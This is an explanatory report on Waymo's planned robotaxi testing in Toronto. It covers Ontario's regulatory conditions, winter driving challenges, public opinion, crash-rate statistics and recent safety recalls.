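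Cities cannot veto the tests, but Waymo must tell them where it will test and give them and the police a plan for how its cars will behave around emergency crews and construction zones. They will probably read the plan closely, since California barred Waymo's cars from freeways over those same two situations. Waymo also needs the ministry's advance approval to test on provincial highways, including the 401 and the 427, the main routes to Pearson.

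One of the province's conditions may not fit the way Waymo works. A company applying to run driverless vehicles must be able to "monitor and control the vehicle if required", and the province's guide refers to a remote operator. Waymo's remote assistance staff do not steer or brake. The ministry might accept the ability to order a stop as control. If it requires someone who can drive the car remotely, Waymo would have to add a function that it has chosen not to rely on elsewhere.

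Each car needs at least $5 million in liability insurance, or $8 million if it seats eight or more passengers. The owner must report any collision, however minor, within ten days, giving its location, apparent cause and any injuries or damage. Participants also meet the ministry twice a year and file an annual report, which covers disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over.

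These reports go to the province, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them. Californians can look up how many driverless rides Waymo gives each month, but unless Ontario releases its figures, people in Toronto may have to judge the tests from Waymo's own statements and what they see on the street.

The province can also withdraw an approval if it believes that testing has been or will be unsafe. The withdrawal takes effect on the day the company receives the notice.

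### Whether Waymo could charge for rides

The regulation does not mention fares, but it allows a car on the road "only for testing purposes", so any dispute would be about whether a paid ride can also be a test.

Ontario's testing programme could plausibly cover a short trial with a few hundred invited riders. Phoenix and San Francisco both had paid stages that their airports treated as trials, and Ontario already tolerates business use of test vehicles. The Californian company Gatik began using 50 automated trucks to make deliveries for the grocer Loblaw under the same programme in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026). But those trucks carry groceries rather than passengers, and a permanent taxi service open to anyone with the app would be very hard to describe as testing.

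The regulation's expiry on 13 October 2027 is a more serious obstacle. Its ban on automated vehicles would end then, but Waymo could hardly treat that as permission. The regulation also exempts driverless cars from a stunt-driving rule against driving with nobody in the driver's seat, and that exemption would end too.

The province could easily extend the programme. In November 2025, it set the current date with a one-sentence amendment, the Government of Ontario's *Pilot Project* (2025), which took effect the day it was filed. It could move the date again the same way, and it has more reason to now that a well-known company and its local partner are in the programme, but the extended programme would still be for testing.

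Permanent rules for a commercial service would take more work, and the province has been slow to make larger changes. It consulted the public on amendments to the pilot in autumn 2021 and was still reviewing the comments in July 2023. It eventually dropped the proposals, according to the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles Pilot Project* (2021). At that pace, rules begun today would not be ready for 2028.

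### City licences and federal vehicle standards

Toronto has more formal power over a taxi service than Orlando does. Chapter 546 of its municipal code requires licences for taxis, limousines and app-based companies such as Uber, and for their drivers (City of Toronto, 2024). Waymo looks most like an app-based company. But a system that licenses individual drivers has no obvious place for driverless cars, so the council would probably have to amend the code or create a new type of licence.

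A limit on vehicle numbers is also possible. In late 2024, city staff proposed capping app-based licences at the 80,429 already issued, according to blogTO's *Rideshare driver speaks out against Toronto's new cap on Uber and Lyft* (2024). The proposal exempted zero-emission vehicles, and all of Waymo's cars are electric. Such a cap would have restricted human drivers in petrol cars but not robotaxis, which is surely not what the drivers seeking protection wanted.

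McGrath suggests that the city could limit how many robotaxis operate in the busiest districts at the busiest hours, or use its licensing power to impose what would amount to a congestion charge on driverless cars. He also notes that the province could overrule either measure, as it has overruled Toronto on bike lanes and speed enforcement.

In July, before the announcement, Councillor Dianne Saxe made the more modest request that the council have staff start planning kerb space with autonomous vehicles in mind, with a progress update in 2027 (Saxe, 2026). The update would come only just in time for a 2028 launch.

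The federal government regulates the cars themselves through the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which sets standards for new and imported vehicles. A car that doesn't meet them needs an exemption from Transport Canada before Ontario will allow it to be tested. A legal commentary published by Mondaq describes the federal rules as a baseline to which provinces add their own rules for testing.

The Jaguar is an ordinary consumer model before Waymo adds its equipment, and the main condition for using it is that the conversion must not break any federal standard. The Ojai has a steering wheel and pedals, so it avoids the problem that delayed Zoox's fares in Las Vegas, but it would still have to meet Canadian standards in every other respect. Waymo has not said which vehicle will carry Toronto's first passengers.

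Federal standards may also change before 2028. Transport Canada took comments until 1 May 2026 on a United Nations regulation for automated driving systems. It asked, among other things, whether Canadian driving conditions pose risks that the regulation does not cover. Snow is a likely example.

### What snow does to a robotaxi

Snow interferes with all three main types of sensor. Cameras need contrast, and a white car beside a white snowbank under a white sky offers very little. Slush and road salt also splash onto the lens. Falling flakes reflect lidar's laser pulses and appear as a cloud of small objects in front of the car. Software can remove many of them, since a flake shows up in one scan and is gone in the next, but filtering too aggressively may also remove a real obstacle.

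Radar works best in falling snow because its waves are much longer than those of light and pass through the snow with little loss. However, it produces a coarser picture, so it can detect an object ahead more easily than it can distinguish a cyclist from a bin. A layer of wet snow over the sensor also weakens the signal.

Waymo's camera cleaners and its radar software for snow are meant to reduce some of the effects of winter weather on its sensors. Using three types of sensor also helps, because they do not all degrade at the same rate.

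Snow also hides lane markings. This is less of a problem for Waymo than for a system that steers by them, because Waymo's map records where the lanes are. But to use the map, the car has to match its surroundings to it, and snow can bury kerbs and change the shape of objects near the ground. Buildings and poles still work as landmarks. After a heavy snowfall, human drivers also stop following the official lanes and follow the tyre tracks of the car in front, so three lanes may become two. A robotaxi that kept precisely to its mapped lane would then get in the way of other traffic.

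Ploughs push the snow to the side of the street, where it can stay for weeks. Parked cars then stand further out, cyclists move into the traffic lane, and a street where two cars can normally pass may have room for only one. It is also hardest to find a place to stop in these conditions. Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld wanted to see the Ojai repeat its Las Vegas parking manoeuvre in them. The passenger would also have to get over the snowbank.

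Better sensors can't improve a road's grip. Once a car is braking, the distance it needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice the product of the road's grip and the acceleration of gravity. The table uses typical values for grip.

| Surface | Grip | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Braking distance from 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 14 m | 5 m |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 49 m | 18 m |
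| Ice | 0.1 | 98 m | 35 m |

On packed snow, a car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h can stop in roughly the distance it would need at 50 km/h on a dry road. On ice, even 30 km/h is too fast for a busy street. Software may react sooner than a person, and at 50 km/h reacting a second sooner shortens the stopping distance by 14 metres on any surface. That equals the braking distance on dry asphalt but only a seventh of it on ice. The car therefore has to recognise a slippery patch before it needs to brake, and Waymo's Toronto announcement does not explain how it does this or how it handles narrowed streets.

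### How much winter experience Waymo has

In July 2025, Waymo's David Margines told a Boston City Council hearing that the company had not yet vetted its technology for snow, GBH (2025) reported. Waymo was then testing in snowy places to prepare for cities like Boston.

Neither Waymo's February claim about extreme winters nor its more cautious Toronto page includes results, such as the number of kilometres driven on snow or how often a safety driver took over. Most of Waymo's experience doesn't show how its cars would handle such winters either. The City of Toronto's *Automated Vehicle Pilot in Toronto*, a staff report on an earlier trial, noted that robotaxis and similar services had grown mainly in places with less snow and rain than Ontario. At the end of 2025, blogTO (2025) wrote that none of the American cities Waymo served was known for its winters.

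Waymo began carrying invited riders in Denver in September, so this is its first winter with public passengers in a city that regularly gets heavy snow. Denver is a good test of driving during a storm but a weaker test of driving afterwards, because its snow often melts within days, while Toronto's can thaw, refreeze and narrow the streets for much longer. Waymo gave no reason for leaving Denver out of its October openings, but a cautious company would want to operate there through a winter first.

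Waymo could also stop the service during the worst storms, as it did in San Antonio after the flood. If Toronto had ten such days a year, the cars would still be available on 97% of days. However, people would most want a ride on the days without service, and a pause of a day or two would not help with a snowbank that lasts three weeks.

### Streetcars and cyclists

Toronto's streetcars run on rails in the middle of many downtown streets, and drivers from elsewhere often do not know the rule for passing them. Where there is no platform in the road, passengers step off directly into the next lane, and Ontario law requires vehicles in that lane to stop behind the open doors. Waymo's software has to recognise the doors, wait for people coming from both the streetcar and the pavement, and move off only when the doors have closed. Waymo already has some experience with rail vehicles on the streets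 of San Francisco.

A badly placed stop disrupts more people on a streetcar route than on most streets, because streetcars can't steer around obstacles. A robotaxi that stops half a metre too far from the kerb can hold up a streetcar and all those behind it. This is more likely in winter, when snowbanks force cars to stop farther out. The two minutes the Ojai needed to clear a car park in Las Vegas would have delayed a hundred or more people on a busy streetcar line.

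The tracks also affect cyclists, because a narrow tyre can get caught in the groove beside a rail. Cyclists often swing out to cross the rails at a wide angle, which can look like a sudden swerve to a driver who doesn't expect it. Waymo's software should be able to learn this habit from local driving. Opening doors are another danger to cyclists. A robotaxi has no driver to tell passengers getting out that a bicycle is coming, so the car has to warn them or stop away from the bike lane.

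In a mid-November poll by Liaison Strategies, 45% of Toronto residents expected driverless cars to make the streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, while 19% expected them to make the streets safer. Few respondents can have had much experience of sharing a road with a driverless car, so their answers measure trust more than risk. The poll also took place within days of California's freeway ban.

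### The arguments in Toronto

Waymo's main argument is safety. It says that in more than 400 million driverless kilometres, its cars have had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates. Steven Waslander, a professor at the University of Toronto, gave CP24 (2026) the usual explanation for such an advantage, which is that the cars look in all directions at once and don't get tired or bored.

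Zeeshan Qadri, the president of AUVSI Maple Canada, an industry group for uncrewed vehicles, went further, telling Vorano that Waymo had reduced the accident rate in every city where it launched. Waymo's figure compares its cars with human drivers, so it does not show that a city's accident rate fell. A fleet that makes a small share of a city's trips could be extremely safe without visibly affecting the city's total. Sceptics quoted by BNN Bloomberg say that automated cars struggle in heavy traffic and bad weather, and Waymo has not yet published the evidence that would answer them, at least on weather.

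Toronto's experience with automated vehicles has not helped Waymo's plan. Magna, a car parts maker and Waymo's manufacturing partner, planned to test up to 20 small automated delivery vehicles in the city from the spring of 2025. According to blogTO, that trial had problems even in summer. A different company developed the vehicles, so the trial is poor evidence about Waymo's software, but they are the automated vehicles that many residents have heard of.

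In April, Mayor Olivia Chow and Premier Doug Ford both publicly raised concerns about the effect on local jobs, and Chow's office told CP24 that protecting jobs was her priority. Ford's government still approved the tests six months later, which fits McGrath's view that the province broadly favours automated vehicles as part of its support for the car industry.

Waymo replies that it and its partners will invest in "hundreds of roles over time" in maintenance, test driving and customer service. Even 500 new jobs would equal less than 1% of the 80,429 app-based licences, although many licence holders drive only occasionally and Waymo would not replace them all. Laura Miller of Uber Canada told Casaletto that human drivers and automated cars would work side by side. Uber has partnerships with more than 30 companies that develop automated cars, including Toronto's Waabi, so it can benefit from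 the technology even if its drivers do not.

The case for the drivers has come mostly from others. Technologists for Democracy, a volunteer group of tech workers and advocates, started a petition against Waymo in April. *Tell Doug Ford* (Khasir, 2026) describes the group's fear that taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers will lose their work to software engineers in California and low-paid support staff abroad. *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the group asked officials to pause the rollout and consult residents on the day of Waymo's announcement. Waymo's promise of local jobs meets part of the objection about jobs, because somebody in Toronto has to clean and repair the cars, but it does not help drivers who lose their fares.

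The petition also raises a privacy concern. Robotaxis film the street wherever they go, and the group worries that American police could obtain images of Canadians. The province requires a cybersecurity plan, which protects the data from theft but not from a lawful demand, and its published conditions don't limit what the cameras may record. The city corresponded with the federal and Ontario privacy commissioners about automated vehicles in the autumn of 2025, and the letters are attached to the City of Toronto's *Automated Vehicle Program Update*.

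McGrath considers congestion the best objection, since more cars won't solve any of Toronto's problems and a cautious robotaxi will irritate the drivers behind it. Waymo says its cars will complement public transport, walking and cycling. They could do so for a trip home after the last train, but they also drive many miles empty, and Khasir expects better-off passengers to leave the subway for them. A columnist in The Globe and Mail argues that slow streetcars are what make robotaxis attractive, so a city that sped up its streetcars would have less reason to worry about them. A hundred robotaxis would hardly change Toronto's total traffic, but several thousand might, so McGrath's advice to write the rules while the fleet is small makes sense.

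Some disability organisations see more to gain. Michelle McQuigge, who runs BALANCE for Blind Adults, called Waymo's early contact with her group encouraging. A car that comes at any hour may greatly help people who cannot drive, provided that it stops somewhere they can safely reach on foot, even when there are snowbanks in winter.

### What residents would accept

The Liaison poll reached 1,000 people by automated telephone calls and has a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. Wilson reports that 64% supported tests with a human driver, but only 36% would allow paid rides without one, and 51% were opposed. Support was 47% among people aged 18 to 34 and 22% among those 65 and older.

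| What should happen next | Share |
|---|---|
| Keep testing with a driver, no public driverless rides | 35% |
| Try driverless rides in selected areas | 30% |
| End testing | 18% |
| Allow an ongoing paid service | 11% |

41% would accept driverless rides in some form and 53% would not. A politician could read this as support for, at most, a limited trial, which is roughly how Waymo starts in every city.

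The poll is less discouraging as a forecast of business. When both rides cost $20 and had the same wait, 15% chose Waymo and 71% chose a car with a driver. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, its share rose to 27%. A company with a few hundred cars does not need most of the city as customers, and 15% of Toronto is many people. Waymo may find it hard to offer that discount, though, since it was the more expensive ride in the one direct comparison from Orlando.

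### How the date compares with other cities

Waymo's record in other cities suggests that it has allowed plenty of time to meet its 2028 target in Toronto. The starting points below are the first known testing for San Antonio and Orlando, but the company's announcement for Las Vegas and Toronto.

| City | Start | First invited riders | Time taken | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | May 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 9 months | 14 October 2026 |
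| Orlando | Summer 2025 or earlier | 24 February 2026 | 5 months or more | 15 April 2026 |
| Las Vegas | 3 November 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 10 months | Not by early November 2026 |
| Toronto | 16 October 2026 | 2028 (target) | 14 to 26 months | No date |

If Toronto took as long as Las Vegas, where Waymo had already driven on and off for years, it would get its first riders in late August 2027. The target allows at least four more months, and up to 16 if service starts at the end of 2028. A suspension as long as San Antonio's would use up the four months but not the full 16.

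Waymo has good reason to want the extra time. None of the three American cities has a real winter, and none needed a new law while the tests were under way. By January 2028 Waymo will have spent one full winter and the start of a second in Toronto, with people driving the cars by hand for much of the first. If it wants to test without a driver for a whole winter before it carries the public, it could plausibly do so in 2027–28 at the earliest and offer the first rides in the spring of 2028 or later, which would still meet the target. But Ontario's regulation expires on 13 October 2027, so without an extension Waymo would lose its permission to test just before that winter.

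## Waymo's crash record, recalls and investigations

Waymo's claim in Toronto that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers is based on data through June 2026. Waymo reports that by then its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five areas: Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). The company compares its crashes on those miles, regardless of fault, with the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. The comparison does not include Orlando, San Antonio or Las Vegas.

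| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in Waymo's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

### How the calculation works

The expected number of crashes is the benchmark rate multiplied by the miles driven. For crashes with any reported injury, a rate of 3.77 per million miles over 271.3 million miles gives about 1,023 expected crashes. Waymo had about 182, which is 841 fewer than expected, a reduction of 82%.

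Crash counts vary by chance even when the underlying rate stays the same, so Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. For 182 crashes, the interval is about 157 to 211, which corresponds to a reduction of between 79% and 85%.

The serious-injury figure is less precise. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. The interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. One more crash would have lowered the headline figure from 95% to 93%. These ranges account only for chance, not for errors caused by a badly chosen benchmark.

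Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes. It does not adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

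The rates count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts vehicles, so the human rate has to as well. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting only crashes for human drivers would make them look nearly twice as safe as they are.

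Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly similar from city to city, between 0.52 per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Differences in the human rate therefore account for most of the variation in Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers, which is 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco. In Orlando, the reduction could be well above or below 82% even if Waymo's cars drove exactly as they do elsewhere.

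The reduction also depends on the type of crash. These are the main types among crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
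| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. They are a concern at an airport, where cars stop and start all day, although low speeds at the kerb should keep most of them minor.

### Studies by Waymo, insurers and outsiders

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats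 Are So Good*. The reductions have persisted as the mileage has grown almost fivefold since then.

Insurance claims offer a different kind of evidence, because a liability claim depends partly on who caused the damage. A peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

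The most useful outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes from 2021 to 2024 crash reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard.

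Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, Electrek reported. The reduction is 68%, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% when allowing for chance alone. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The IIHS study also helps explain the rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, according to the abstract of *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the announcement. Most of the remaining rear-end crashes are therefore probably ones in which another vehicle hits a Waymo, and software has a limited ability to prevent those when the driver behind is distracted.

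*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types rather than the crash rate, which needs no mileage data. A language model sorted the written crash reports into federal categories. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit.

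This agrees with the IIHS result, but the two studies use many of the same crash reports. Jang's method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

### Objections to the comparison

Quartz (2026) reported that critics have called for more independent evaluations because so much of the data comes from Waymo. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report the crashes and that anyone can download the figures and repeat the calculation. The best answer to the charge of company bias is IIHS's own analysis, which also found a large reduction, though it still relied on Waymo's mileage figures and written accounts of the crashes.

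Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage. If Tesla applied to serve Orlando's airport, officials would have to ask it for figures that Waymo already publishes.

A second dispute concerns the human drivers Waymo is compared with. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog SF (2026) called the human safety bar far too low. Waymo says it is measuring its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers. When the larger Swiss Re study used a tougher benchmark of recent car models with better safety equipment, the reductions barely changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

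For an airport, the most relevant comparison would be with Uber and taxi drivers, because their passengers are the most likely to switch to Waymo. Waymo says there are no public data on these drivers' mileage and crashes across a wide range of outcomes. If they crash less than average, Waymo's advantage over them is smaller than 82%.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to allow for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 crashes per million miles and the reduction to 74%, so the correction accounts for only part of the reduction. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

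The reporting problem may explain why IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. IIHS included many crashes without injuries, and its researchers had to judge which of those a driver would have reported. Streetsblog SF suggests that inconsistent reporting may have affected the result.

Empty cars complicate the injury comparison. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside, which accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was injured. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone, including people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reply is fairly convincing because the airbag figure shows the same 82% reduction.

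The objection about new cities is harder to answer. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as safe as the average driver would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The evidence was even weaker in March, when the expected number was 1.2, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The more common injury crashes are much better evidence, because human drivers would have had about 56 in Atlanta and Waymo had seven.

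In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% above that of human drivers, but this early result came from a small sample that ended in 2024 and was too uncertain to support a conclusion either way. Waymo's newer data, from 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes, though the two studies count different crashes.

Waymo acknowledges that fatal crashes are too rare for a separate comparison. Americans drive very roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so human drivers would have only three or four deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. The company instead offers a simulation study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo Driver avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation can show that the software reacts well to known dangers, but not how often it would create new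 ones.

### Recalls since late 2025

Waymo normally handles a recall by updating the cars' software or setting a new limit on where they drive. The company owns the cars, so no customer has to take one to a garage. Five recalls since December 2025 are relevant to places where Waymo wants to expand.

| Fault | Recall filed | Vehicles | Change | Did it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | New software by 17 November 2025 | Yes |
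| Driving into floodwater | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on driving where floods are likely | Apparently, in Atlanta in May |
| Entering freeway work zones | 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | New software by 29 June 2026 | Yes, in October and November |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway trips; permanent fix in development | Cars are off freeways |
| Responding badly to manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | New software by 6 November 2026 | No repeat reported by the end of November |

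The two November recalls appear to cover Waymo's whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so 4,488 is the best recent count of its cars.

#### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped but then drove on too soon. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

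Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars were already designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and in some cars it then determined that the car was in the school bus's way and should move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 related citations and no collisions.

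The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils got on and off buses. NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked the company about this on 24 November, a week after the update was complete (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 incidents by January and that they had continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, then opened its own investigation.

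One of the later incidents had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistance worker. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading pupils and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software can reject remote advice, but in this case it followed it. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

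On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not cite every violation.

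In a separate case, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, leaving her with minor injuries. Five days later, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)). The NTSB is also investigating, and neither agency has announced a defect.

#### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, and it ended up in Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton (2026), in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*).

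Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. The car stranded in Atlanta later that month suggests that these limits did not keep cars off every flooded road. Waymo also changed the software before reopening in San Antonio in September.

Stopping for all standing water would also cause problems. SFist (2026) reported that earlier versions of the software sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles, and suggested that Waymo had overcorrected. Orlando has frequent summer thunderstorms, so the cars there need to tell a wet road from an impassable one.

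#### Road works and closed lanes

On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

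In June Waymo updated its software to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It also gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Freeway operations resumed on 25 June, and passengers could ride on freeways again about a month later.

The fix did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. Waymo recorded eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Rivers, none caused a collision or an injury.

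#### Police officers directing traffic

The recall most relevant to airports involved a Waymo that was following an officer's directions at an intersection. Something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car had a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November. Buses and vans often block the view of officers at busy terminals, so Orlando's airport authority could reasonably ask whether the test cars there had the new software.

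These recalls are consistent with the crash statistics. A car can break a rule many times without hitting anyone, so the faults barely affect the injury rate. The statistics also cover years of driving on many versions of the software, while the school bus fault appeared within weeks of a single release. A good long-term average does not guarantee that the latest version has no new faults.

### What clean test runs can prove

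If a car fails on a fraction *p* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it completes *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. At any higher failure rate, the chance of a clean record would be below 5%.

Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The failure rate could still be nearly 3% after 100 clean runs, or 0.3% after 1,000. For ten runs, the approximation gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%. The public cannot calculate a limit for the Orlando runs without knowing how many there were.

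Test runs are still good at finding common faults. If a car blocked a lane on one run in 20, the chance of seeing no such failure in 100 runs would be only 0.6%. Even one successful run shows that a car can get from the street to the kerb and out again. Tests can also reveal local problems that driving in Phoenix would not, such as a wrong lane on the map or a pick-up bay that is too short.

Crashes are far too rare for the same approach. A driver matching the average human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would have one in about 26,500 ten-mile trips, and would complete 100 test runs without one 99.6% of the time. A driver ten times as dangerous would do so 96% of the time, so 100 runs without an injury crash would hardly distinguish between the two.

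To show from test runs alone that its injury-crash rate was below the human average, Waymo would need about 800,000 miles, or 80,000 of these trips, without an injury crash. For serious injuries it would need more than 14 million miles, over 50% more than it had driven in Atlanta by June 2026.

Real test runs are also less informative than the formula implies, because they are not independent. The same software drives the same few roads, often in similar weather and traffic, so a second run may add little new information. A hundred trips on dry weekday mornings would reveal nothing about how the cars handle floodwater, and almost nothing about how they respond to an officer directing holiday traffic.
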